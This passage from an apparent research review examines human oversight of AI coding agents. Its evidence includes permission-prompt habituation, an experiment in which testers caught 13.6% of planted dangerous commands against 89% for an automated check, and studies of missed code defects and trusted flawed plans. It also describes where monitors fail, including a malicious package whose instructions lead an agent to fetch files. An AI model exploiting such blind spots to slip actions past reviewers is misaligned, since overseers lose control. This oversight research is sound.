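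The 102 people in the final analysis saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, but over the three weeks the rate at which they refused risky apps fell from 87% to 64%. In the group whose warnings always had the same design, it fell to 55%. Refusals fell even though participants knew the rule and cared about the risks. Afterwards, they rated their concern about the risky permissions at about 6 out of 7, compared with 2 for the safe ones.

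Another possible explanation for the decline is that participants learned that ignoring the rule had no bad consequences, since the researchers had checked that the apps were safe. But the group whose warnings kept changing their design could have learned this equally well, and it still refused 76% of the risky apps at the end. A warning's design was unrelated to an app's risk, so the 21-point gap between the groups is good evidence that habituation accounts for part of the decline. Either habituation or learning that the apps were safe could have caused the smaller fall in the group with changing designs.

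Habituated users may also fail to notice new content in a familiar dialog. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and co-workers showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession, then changed its message. Only 14% immediately recognised the change. In a 2014 follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third. Vance and colleagues also review a study by Sunshine and co-workers (2009), in which participants remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different. To catch a harmful command in an agent's usual prompt, a user has to notice this kind of change.

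People do heed some warnings, however. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing in May and June 2013. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and phishing, which is the use of fake websites to steal passwords. They more often clicked through SSL warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm a website's identity. The rate for those was 33% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

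The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, but many SSL warnings came from harmless mistakes in a website's setup. Browsers usually could not tell those mistakes from a real attack, so both produced the same kind of warning. People who have seen many false SSL alarms have some reason to expect another. But false alarms alone cannot explain why Chrome users clicked through twice as often as Firefox users. Firefox required three clicks to continue and by default remembered the user's exception for a site, while Chrome required one click and showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt did not isolate the effect of either difference, but they report evidence that users paid less attention to warnings when they saw them more often.

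Clicking through is also an imperfect measure of carelessness. About a fifth of the Firefox users who bypassed an SSL warning first unticked the option to remember their choice, so they were evidently paying attention. Akhawe and Felt found indirect evidence that technically skilled people bypassed warnings more often, perhaps because they recognised false alarms or felt able to cope with the consequences. Akhawe and Felt inferred skill from the use of early test versions of the browsers.

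### Rare dangers

Even someone who reads every request may miss a dangerous one because dangerous requests are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the screens contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything learn to stop searching sooner, occasionally before they reach the target.

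Habituation and the low-prevalence effect can add to each other. Participants in the app-store experiment became less careful even though they saw bad requests every day, with more than a third of the warnings listing a risky permission. A developer may go weeks without seeing a harmful command. Reading a command is different from searching a picture, so the 30% figure does not carry over. Still, the comparison suggests that when an agent seldom proposes anything harmful, the user may be more likely to miss each harmful action, although there will be fewer of them in total.

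### When reading a prompt is worth the time

Reading takes time, and most prompts are harmless, so skipping some of them can be reasonable. A simple model shows when. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *d* the chance that the user will catch the harm if they read the request, *L* the loss if the harmful action goes ahead, and *c* the cost of reading. A user who approves without reading faces an average loss of *p* × *L*. A user who reads pays *c* and still misses some harmful requests, for an average cost of *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Reading is therefore cheaper when

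*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a developer paid $60 an hour takes 20 seconds to read a prompt, so *c* is about $0.33, and that a careful reader catches 80% of harmful requests. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Chance of harm (*p*) | Loss (*L*) | Average benefit of reading (*p* × *d* × *L*) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 | $0.40 | Read |
| 1 in 5,000 | $500 | $0.08 | Skip |
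| 1 in 5,000 | $50,000 | $8.00 | Read |

If approving a harmful request would lose $500, the reviewer should read each request at first, but can skip reading once the agent improves and makes a fifth as many harmful requests. Checking a reliable system less often is sensible in this case, but skipping is badly wrong if the loss could be $50,000.

A user often cannot tell which row of the table applies. For example, 100 of 500,000 requests might be harmful, with 99 of them costing $500 each and one costing $50,000, and all the prompts look alike. Reading every request costs $165,000 and prevents an average of $79,600 in losses. Approving everything unread is therefore cheaper on average, even though it guarantees that the $50,000 action goes ahead.

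Now suppose that the agent's harness can mark the 1% of requests that affect live systems, and that the $50,000 action is among them. Reading only those 5,000 requests costs $1,650 and gives the user an 80% chance of preventing the $50,000 loss, which is worth $40,000 on average. Marking the dangerous requests is enough to make reading them worthwhile, even though neither the agent nor the user has become more careful.

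Experience is a poor guide to such rare events. A developer who answers 100 prompts each working day would need about 20 years to answer 500,000, and might never see the expensive one. A company with 1,000 such developers would answer that many in a week. Less costly but more frequent harm is also hard to rule out from experience. If one request in 100 were harmful, a user would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no harmful requests in 300. At that rate, if each harmful request would cause a $500 loss, reading a prompt is worth $4, so 300 harmless requests are not enough to justify approving the next one unread.

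The chance of catching a harmful request, *d*, depends on the prompt as well as the reader. If `python3 setup.py` runs a script that the user cannot see, *d* might be 5%. Reading the prompt would then be worth only $0.025 on average, even with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500 loss. A more diligent user would waste more time without being much safer. Fatigue also lowers *d*, which gives a tired user more reason to skip each prompt.

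The formula also assumes that the person who reads the prompt bears the loss. If an agent leaks a customer's data, the developer who saved 20 seconds by skipping the prompt may suffer little of the harm. A purely self-interested developer would then skip prompts that society would want them to read. And because the formula uses averages, it understates the case for reading when a single loss would ruin the user.

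The browser data fit the model in one respect, since users heeded warnings that were nearly always correct more often than warnings with many false alarms. The app-store experiment does not fit it as well. The design of a warning made a large difference there, even though it gave participants no information about the app's risk. Someone who was only weighing benefits against drawbacks would have ignored the design. A user can apply the formula to work out when skipping a warning would be reasonable, but people also stop reading without making that calculation.

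### From operators and browsers to users of agents

The mechanisms probably apply to AI agents too, but the rates do not, so the 55% refusal rate from the app store can't be used to estimate what share of dangerous commands developers stop.

Unlike plant operators and pilots, many users of agents have no formal training or defined duty to monitor, and they have other work to do while the agent runs. The 1993 experiment gives reason to expect them to miss failures in those conditions. However, users know what they asked for, which helps them recognise an action unrelated to the task. Software developers can also run tests and undo many mistakes by restoring an earlier version, which a pilot cannot do in flight.

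Agents are also less uniform than the automatic routines in the older experiments. An agent may be reliable when it fixes tests and unreliable when it changes a database, and a model update may alter both. In the 1993 experiment, varying reliability kept people more alert. Agents might have the same effect if users notice the variation. But if most errors stay hidden, users will experience the agent as consistently reliable, which is the condition that led to complacency.

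Browser warnings resemble permission prompts more closely, since both interrupt a task and offer an easy way to continue. But a browser shows a warning because it has detected something suspicious, whereas a coding agent in Manual mode asks before whole categories of action, most of them routine. A prompt is therefore a weaker sign of danger, and users have less reason to take it seriously. Refusing a command may also hold up the job the developer wanted done, while heeding a browser warning blocks access to only one page.

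Laboratory studies of warnings may also overstate how often people ignore them, because participants often have nothing of their own at risk. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues in which 53% of all participants clicked past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own bank details did. In a later study, more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. People who review an agent working on someone else's files may likewise take less care than they would with their own. Experimenters have since hidden dangerous commands among an agent's permission prompts and found that participants caught fewer of them as a session went on. This is more direct evidence about agent oversight than studies of pilots or browser warnings, but these participants,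 too, may have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

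## An experiment with planted dangerous commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether people catch a dangerous command among an agent's permission prompts. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check, in which a second AI system judges each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic reported the results in the article announcing that this check would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code by default, so it was arguing for a change to its own product.

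### What the testers did and knew

Anthropic recruited testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with a coding agent in a test environment, so no real projects were at risk. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

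The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. If they had been warned about a planted command, they would have searched for it. In an online game about approving commands, players missed about a third of the threats over 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The testers missed 86%. The players were presumably looking for bad commands while the testers were busy coding, which may explain part of the gap, but the people and commands also differed.

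Because the error was planted, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, every approval counted here was a mistake. It is unclear from the record why testers approved the command. Some may have clicked without looking, and others may have read the command without understanding it. Neither group's review could have led to a refusal, so both were rubber-stamping. A third group may have understood the command but decided that nothing could do harm in a test environment. Asking testers afterwards what the command would have done could have helped to distinguish these groups.

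### Where people and the check disagreed

Besides the two totals, Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused 6 that the check allowed. The other counts follow by subtraction. Both reviewers caught 137 commands, whether calculated from the check's total (937 − 800) or the people's (143 − 6), so the published figures are consistent. Neither caught the remaining 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

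| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The experiment had enough testers that chance is not a serious worry for the main result. The 95% confidence interval for the human catch rate is about 12% to 16%.

The day after Anthropic published the results, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the check was better than constant approval requests but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands. Judging by the table, a typical tester would have caught few of those. Stopping every command that either the tester or the check refused would have caught 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

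People were also worse at catching the commands that the check missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they should have caught about 16 of those 116. Perhaps the danger in those commands was less obvious, making them harder for both people and the check to catch.

The number of dangerous commands stopped depends heavily on which reviewer makes the final decision. If the check had referred each suspicious command to the tester instead of blocking it, and the testers had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands and stopped only 137. People might take more care over a rare request marked as dangerous, as browser users did with malware warnings, but the experiment did not include such requests.

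### The fall in longer sessions

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, finds this pattern more informative than the headline figure and concludes that attention declines over a session.

That is plausible, given the earlier research on habituation. But Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned testers to see the planted command early or late. If the testers worked at their own pace, those who clicked fastest would have reached the most prompts, and they may have been careless from the start.

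A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose careful testers catch 20% of dangerous commands, quick clickers catch 3%, and both rates stay constant during the session. If careful testers make up 80% of the people who see the command early but only 10% of those who see it late, the catch rate falls from 16.6% to 4.7% without anyone becoming tired. This is close to the published fall.

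The check's steady performance makes it less likely that the commands planted late were harder to recognise, because then the check would probably have missed more of them too. A different mix of people remains a possible explanation.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so Anthropic could not track how one person's performance declined over time, as Vance and colleagues did with their app store. Anthropic could have separated the effect of fatigue from differences between testers by placing the planted command at random and giving everyone the same number of prompts. It would also help to know how many testers were in the late group. With 100 people, a 5% rate would mean five refusals and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%.

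Even if fatigue caused the entire fall in the refusal rate, it would explain few of the mistakes. At the early rate of 17%, about 179 of the 1,053 testers would have refused the command, only 36 more than did. The other 874 would still have approved it. Some may already have had a habit of approving from earlier work with agents, and some may never have known what to look for. Either way, fewer prompts per session would not be enough to make them good reviewers.

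### The missing false alarms

A catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a reviewer refuses. Someone who refused every request would catch every dangerous command but make the agent useless. Someone who refused 13.6% of requests at random would, on average, catch the same share of dangerous commands as the testers did.

Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate from the experiment for either reviewer. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so they had some ability to tell the difference. On the same assumption, they could barely tell the difference after 50 prompts, when they would refuse 5% of dangerous prompts and 3% of harmless ones. These comparisons are rough because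 the 3% figure comes from different people doing different work.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a false-alarm rate of 0.4% that Anthropic reported for the check on real traffic. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous. A check that catches 89% of them and has a 0.4% false-alarm rate stops 89 dangerous requests and about 400 harmless ones. Vonk gives a false-alarm rate of 8.5% for the check's fast first stage, before a slower second stage clears most of the flagged requests. At that rate, the check would stop about 8,500 harmless requests to catch the same 89 dangerous ones, and many users would probably switch it off.

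The 0.4% figure makes it unlikely that the check did well by blocking almost everything. But the figure comes from other data, and Anthropic has changed the check since first reporting that number. The experiment should have measured both rates in the same sessions.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure both. In its test set, dangerous tasks have "safe twins", harmless counterparts that a reviewer should allow. The paper's automated approver, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and examines the effects before deciding. Harmful outcomes still occurred in 7.8% of cases, and Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. Anthropic could have shown some testers a safe twin at the same point in the session, such as a command to delete a temporary folder instead of the user's home folder. If testers had refused the safe and dangerous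 commands equally often, their refusals would have shown caution but no ability to recognise danger.

### Who the testers were and what they saw

Anthropic's article calls the participants "paid professional testers" in its text and "paid developers" in its chart. A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News found the gap between people and the check "absurdly high" and asked how experienced the testers were. The article does not break the results down by skill. If many testers could not read shell commands fluently, the experiment measured their knowledge as much as their attention, and its results would be weaker evidence about senior engineers.

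Developers with their own files at risk might well refuse more often than the testers did, as the bank-website study suggests, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the check. Other features of the experiment probably helped the testers, since they knew someone was evaluating them and the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

Clearly dangerous commands may also have been easier for the check to catch, because Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The article does not list the planted commands, identify who wrote them or give the number of different ones. If the experimenters reused a small set, 1,053 testers would give a precise estimate of how people respond to that set, but the check's 89% would be based on only a few examples.

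Real commands can be much harder to judge. Willison describes a malicious package whose instructions tell an agent to fetch some files before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary preparation, and Willison doubts that any version of the check could stop it. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems. In tests where the harmful behaviour was hidden inside the tools a command used, each of the six allowed harmful outcomes in at least 35.3% of cases.

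The same command can be dangerous for one user and harmless for another. The scalex.dev game's author gives the example of an agent reading `.zshrc`, a command-line settings file. Many people keep passwords for online services in that file, so letting the agent read it exposes them, while people who store their passwords elsewhere risk less. The author concludes that developers are being asked to make security judgements without all the relevant information, and sees Anthropic's result as confirmation that asking the user about everything does not work.

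The average could also include a few excellent reviewers. With one planted command per person, a 13.6% catch rate could mean that every tester catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one tester in seven catches nearly all of them. The second possibility would be a good reason to let careful people keep their prompts. The table is evidence against the extreme case in which those testers catch everything, since they should then have caught about 16 of the commands that the check missed. But some testers may have been far better than average. According to Vonk, Anthropic acknowledges that people who really were reviewing every command by hand give something up when they switch to the check.

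Manual approval also has uses other than catching dangerous commands. One Hacker News commenter approves everything manually to keep the agent from wasting effort on features nobody requested, and another does so to understand the code as it develops. An experiment that counts only refusals of dangerous commands doesn't measure these benefits.

### More prompts, not more autonomy

The testers had answered different numbers of prompts before the dangerous one, but all of them were approving individual actions. The experiment did not compare agents at different levels of autonomy, so the fall from 17% to 5% cannot show that people review worse when an agent is more autonomous.

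Replacing the prompts with the automated check would make the agent more autonomous. Anthropic compared the check's decisions with the testers' decisions on the same commands, but it did not report how a second group behaved while the check was running. They might have used the time they saved to examine the finished code, or stopped following the agent's work altogether.

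## Experiments on checking an agent's plans and finished work

Users who see no permission prompts can still review an agent's plan before it starts and its work when it finishes. In experiments on both kinds of review, most people did some checking, but often in ways that could not have revealed the error.

### How users describe their own checking

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times when they accepted its output without checking it carefully. The users said they checked less when an error would matter little, when they were short of time, or when the AI had done well so far. One user checked a system's work at first and then decided, "Let it do it."

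Some users skipped checks on purpose, and one of them called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had skipped them. One user started verifying output again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Even a long exchange could be mindless if the user mostly sent replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

People can describe only the lapses they eventually noticed, so the researchers couldn't use interviews to measure how often checking fails. They needed tasks in which they knew where the errors were, and they chose programming partly because tests can determine whether code is correct.

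### Six tasks, two silent defects

In the main experiment, 36 people aged 19 to 35 each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and make changes. They could submit the function only after it passed a set of automated tests, which they couldn't see. The instructions warned them that passing did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

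The agent wrote correct code for two of the six tasks. For another two, its code contained a silent defect, an error that the tests did not reveal. For the remaining two, the code failed the tests and a comment explained what was wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues split the tasks into two rounds, each with one task of each kind, and varied the order between participants. After the first round, they showed participants how their three solutions had done.

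Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). A lack of information cannot explain the misses, because participants had the full requirements, the code and the means to test it, unlike the testers who saw Anthropic's planted command in a permission prompt.

### A test that would have found the defect

One task was to work out what each member of an organisation owed, given a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

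Suppose a participant tests the function with a $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge. This is a sensible test of a real requirement, but it can't expose the defect because the faulty code also returns the correct answer, $50. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check the code" might not expose it either. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would expose it, because the total should be zero and the faulty code returns $50. The participant then has to notice that $50 is wrong, correct the code and run the test again. Reading the lines that handle refunds could also reveal the problem.

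Nine of the 12 people who received this defect fixed it, the best result for any task. Only one in 12 fixed the defect in a task about merging overlapping classes held in the same room. The agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the code merged a class ending at 10:00 with one starting at 10:00. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on that task and 6.1 on billing. The extra time didn't help people who never thought to test a class that started exactly when another ended.

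The 39% average therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. If all six had been like the billing error, the participants would have looked like good reviewers.

### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, test inputs and other recorded actions to trace how far each review got. Their counts cover all 43 misses.

| Furthest point the participant reached | Defects missed |
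|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the broken one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In the first 29 cases, participants did not check the code for any particular error. Those reviews come close to rubber-stamping, even though most involved extra work. The five participants who tested the wrong requirement did better, since they could have caught a different error. However, the record is incomplete because it doesn't show when someone silently read the right line and misunderstood it.

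Participants' main difficulty was producing the right evidence. They did so in 35 of the 71 tasks and fixed the defect in 26 of those. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not cover differences between uppercase and lowercase letters, tested some and found the error. Another ran the visible tests, saw them pass and "assumed the solution was correct". Some had the agent write the tests, which may leave out the requirement that the agent overlooked.

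Results improved from 10 of 36 defects in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. Participants did extra checks about equally often, in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second. The clearest change was in how they read the evidence. When they had produced evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

The participants may have improved through practice, or because they had just learned that some of their work was wrong. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Developers rarely receive a list of the faulty work they have approved, so ordinary experience with an agent may not bring the same improvement.

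### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully reviewers think they have checked the work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check it, such as reading code, running tests or asking questions. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the error. In the billing task, a participant who reran the supplied example three times and felt sure of the result would show perceived and behavioural oversight but not effective oversight.

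Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their first-round results did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate.

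Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparisons between the same person's checks, not between different people. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the defect they fixed. They gave these ratings after finishing each task, so finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

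Time on task is similarly hard to interpret. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 on those in which they missed it. Anyone who found a defect also had to correct it and test the code again, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviews are better. In successful reviews, participants also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62%, against 43% in unsuccessful ones), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate, recorded with smart glasses and a watch, did not reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

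The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose with their skill in Python, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but even the advanced programmers missed more than two in five. Experience with AI agents had no detectable link with success. People who delegate work to agents every day may get better at delegating without getting better at finding the agents' errors.

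Professionals might do better or worse than the participants in these experiments. One participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, and a developer responsible for a live system might check more carefully and may also know the code well. But each participant had a single short function to review and a written list of requirements, while an agent working for several hours may change dozens of files in response to a vague request.

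### After a visible failure

Noticing one failure may make people more vigilant, as happened with the interviewee and the nonexistent article. Participants in the experiment fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. A single success may be enough to end the extra vigilance.

The evidence is thin because the 11 tasks came from six people and the difference was barely statistically significant. The counts are also inconsistent. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants caught 40% of the silent defects that came after a visible failure, which is 14 of 35, but the two groups' counts, 12 and 1, total 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its result becomes 2 of 11 and the difference is weaker.

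Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%) as on those that came before it (39%). This comparison is also confounded, because half of the "before" tasks came in the second round, when participants had already seen a visible failure in the first. The interval between the failure and the next review might matter, but testing that would require a larger experiment that varies the interval.

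### Plans that look right

Developers sometimes rely heavily on reviewing an agent's plan. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an agent's plans. In the study, 248 online participants worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. It ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models of 2026.

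The researchers independently varied participants' control over the plan and over its execution, which gave four groups of about 60 people. Some participants could edit the plan, while others had to accept it as written. During execution, some could approve, correct or replace each action, while for others the agent ran the whole plan by itself.

Before execution, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated three of the six original plans as flawed. The table shows results for the group that could not change the plan or the actions. The trust figures are calculated from the paper's measure of how often participants' trust matched the plan's quality.

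| Task | Rating of the plan (out of 5) | Participants who trusted it | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of this group trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a sound one. Their trust also did not track the share of runs that were correct, which ranged from none to almost all.

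In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and separately to convert 5,000 dollars into euros. The plan included both transactions but put them in the same main step. Because the agent could take only one action per step, it left one transaction out. Participants in the groups that could edit plans could fix this by clicking a button to split the step, and the tutorial had explained the one-action rule. Even so, only 10% to 13% of the runs in those groups ended correctly. Someone who had forgotten the rule would have seen a plan that covered everything the user wanted.

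Working on a plan did not make people more critical of it, although He and colleagues had expected it to. In all four groups, participants' trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time. A person who trusted all six original plans without reading them would have scored exactly half.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and some of their changes made good plans worse. In the alarm task, where the original plan was perfect, the agent succeeded in 95% and 89% of runs in the two groups that could not edit it, and in 75% and 82% in the two groups that could. Editing plans, like running extra tests on code, was not a reliable sign of effective oversight.

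Involvement during execution helped more in one task, the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often then chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Participants who could step in during execution got a correct result in 22% to 23% of runs, compared with 3% to 6% for those who could not. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% with no involvement, 53% with involvement in execution only, 47% with involvement in planning only and 56% with both. These differences were not statistically significant.

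Participants who were involved at a stage found the work more demanding and became less confident in their decisions, but they did not get better at telling good plans from bad ones.

### Why the plans misled people

He and colleagues suggest the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of the user's requirements. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." Another found planning hard and mostly left the plans alone because they looked fine.

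This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. They could have shown some participants the same flawed plans in a less polished form to see whether trust fell. Participants may instead have trusted the agent in general, or had too little at stake to look closely. Their bonus was five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

The study also scored some reasonable trust as misplaced and some unreasonable trust as correct, because it asked about the outcome but judged the answers by the quality of the plan. Trusting the credit card plan counted as a mistake, even though the agent carried it out correctly in 78% of the fully automatic runs. Trusting the plan for Japan counted as good judgement, even though it nearly always ended badly.

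That mismatch points to a limit of plan approval, since a user can judge what a plan says without being able to predict how the agent will carry it out. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, also cites research in which people did not reliably prefer the plans that helped them carry out a task.

Ordinary users might do worse than these participants at the same tasks, because the study by He and colleagues left out everyone who failed an attention check and four people who produced unusually many poor plans.

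### Experiments that change the agent's autonomy

An experiment that isolates the effect of autonomy would give people the same agent and the same errors and change only when the agent involves them. Few experiments come close, and none appears to use Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. *Plan-Then-Execute* is one of the closest, since everyone had the same agent and started with the same plans. Its fully automatic group roughly matches level 5, and the other groups had more control over the plan, the actions or both.

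*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's request. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond it.

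One group approved or refused every action. For another group, an AI model let eight actions run and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The last group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Excess actions approved when prompted | Excess actions blocked overall |
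|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model referred some actions | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The first two rows are the most useful for the question of autonomy, because both groups had to decide on the same seven excess actions. Removing eight other prompts did not make people refuse more of these actions. They refused slightly fewer, though that difference could easily be chance. But the session took about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a developer who answers a hundred.

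People who set their own rules blocked the fewest actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was at work, and then they usually said yes. Their 67% approval rate is not directly comparable with the others, because anyone who chose "never" for private data was not asked about it and so could not refuse. That cannot explain why they blocked fewer actions, since actions stopped by a "never" rule count as blocked. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs.

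Yan added some participants to the rules group later, without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result. A more serious limitation is that excess actions were not always unwelcome. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% agreed to a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might appreciate. Approving an action like this is weaker evidence of carelessness than approving a command that deletes the user's files. Participants also had none of their own money or messages at risk.

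In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people used four oversight strategies on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely they involved the user. Problematic actions were less common with plan-based strategies, but users were not correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible. Whether users intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement.

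People can supervise agents well when they are ready to stop them. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which studied website designs that manipulate users, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This is safe when finishing the task matters little, but it would be a problem for someone who needs the work done. Eight participants also said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions that changed too quickly.

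*When Should Users Check?* (2025) examines how often an agent should ask for confirmation, and Microsoft Research's *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examines how to display an agent's activity.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) shows the clearest benefits of greater autonomy. In the study, 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot worked with both Copilot and OpenHands, an agent that can edit files and run code by itself. They completed 60% of tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. Tasks they completed correctly took 12.5 minutes of their own time with OpenHands and 25.1 with Copilot. But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better. One student explained that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes.

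That difference in understanding fell just short of statistical significance, and the study did not measure whether students noticed errors in the tools' output. OpenHands could also do things that Copilot could not, such as setting up the software needed to run the code, so the gain in correct work may be due as much to its greater capability as to its greater autonomy.

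## What usage records and interviews show about deployed agents

Usage records cover many more people than the experiments do, and those people are doing their own work, but the records seldom show whether an approved action was a mistake. In Anthropic's records, experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without approval prompts more often than new users do, and they also interrupt it more often. These users may have stopped paying attention to individual actions, or found a better way to supervise the agent.

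### Experience, auto-approve and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The company could analyse whole sessions in Claude Code, but only individual tool calls in its public API, which customers use to build their own agents. The researchers could not read the transcripts because of privacy rules, so they had Claude classify them, for example by task complexity, and checked its labels against internal data where they could.

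Claude Code asked for approval by default when Anthropic measured how often users turned on full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of their sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic also counted how often users interrupted a turn, which lasts from the user's message until the agent stops working. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

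These figures do not measure how individuals changed. The study included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start. Anthropic interprets the gradual increase as steadily growing trust, but some of the increase could come from lighter users dropping out of the comparison.

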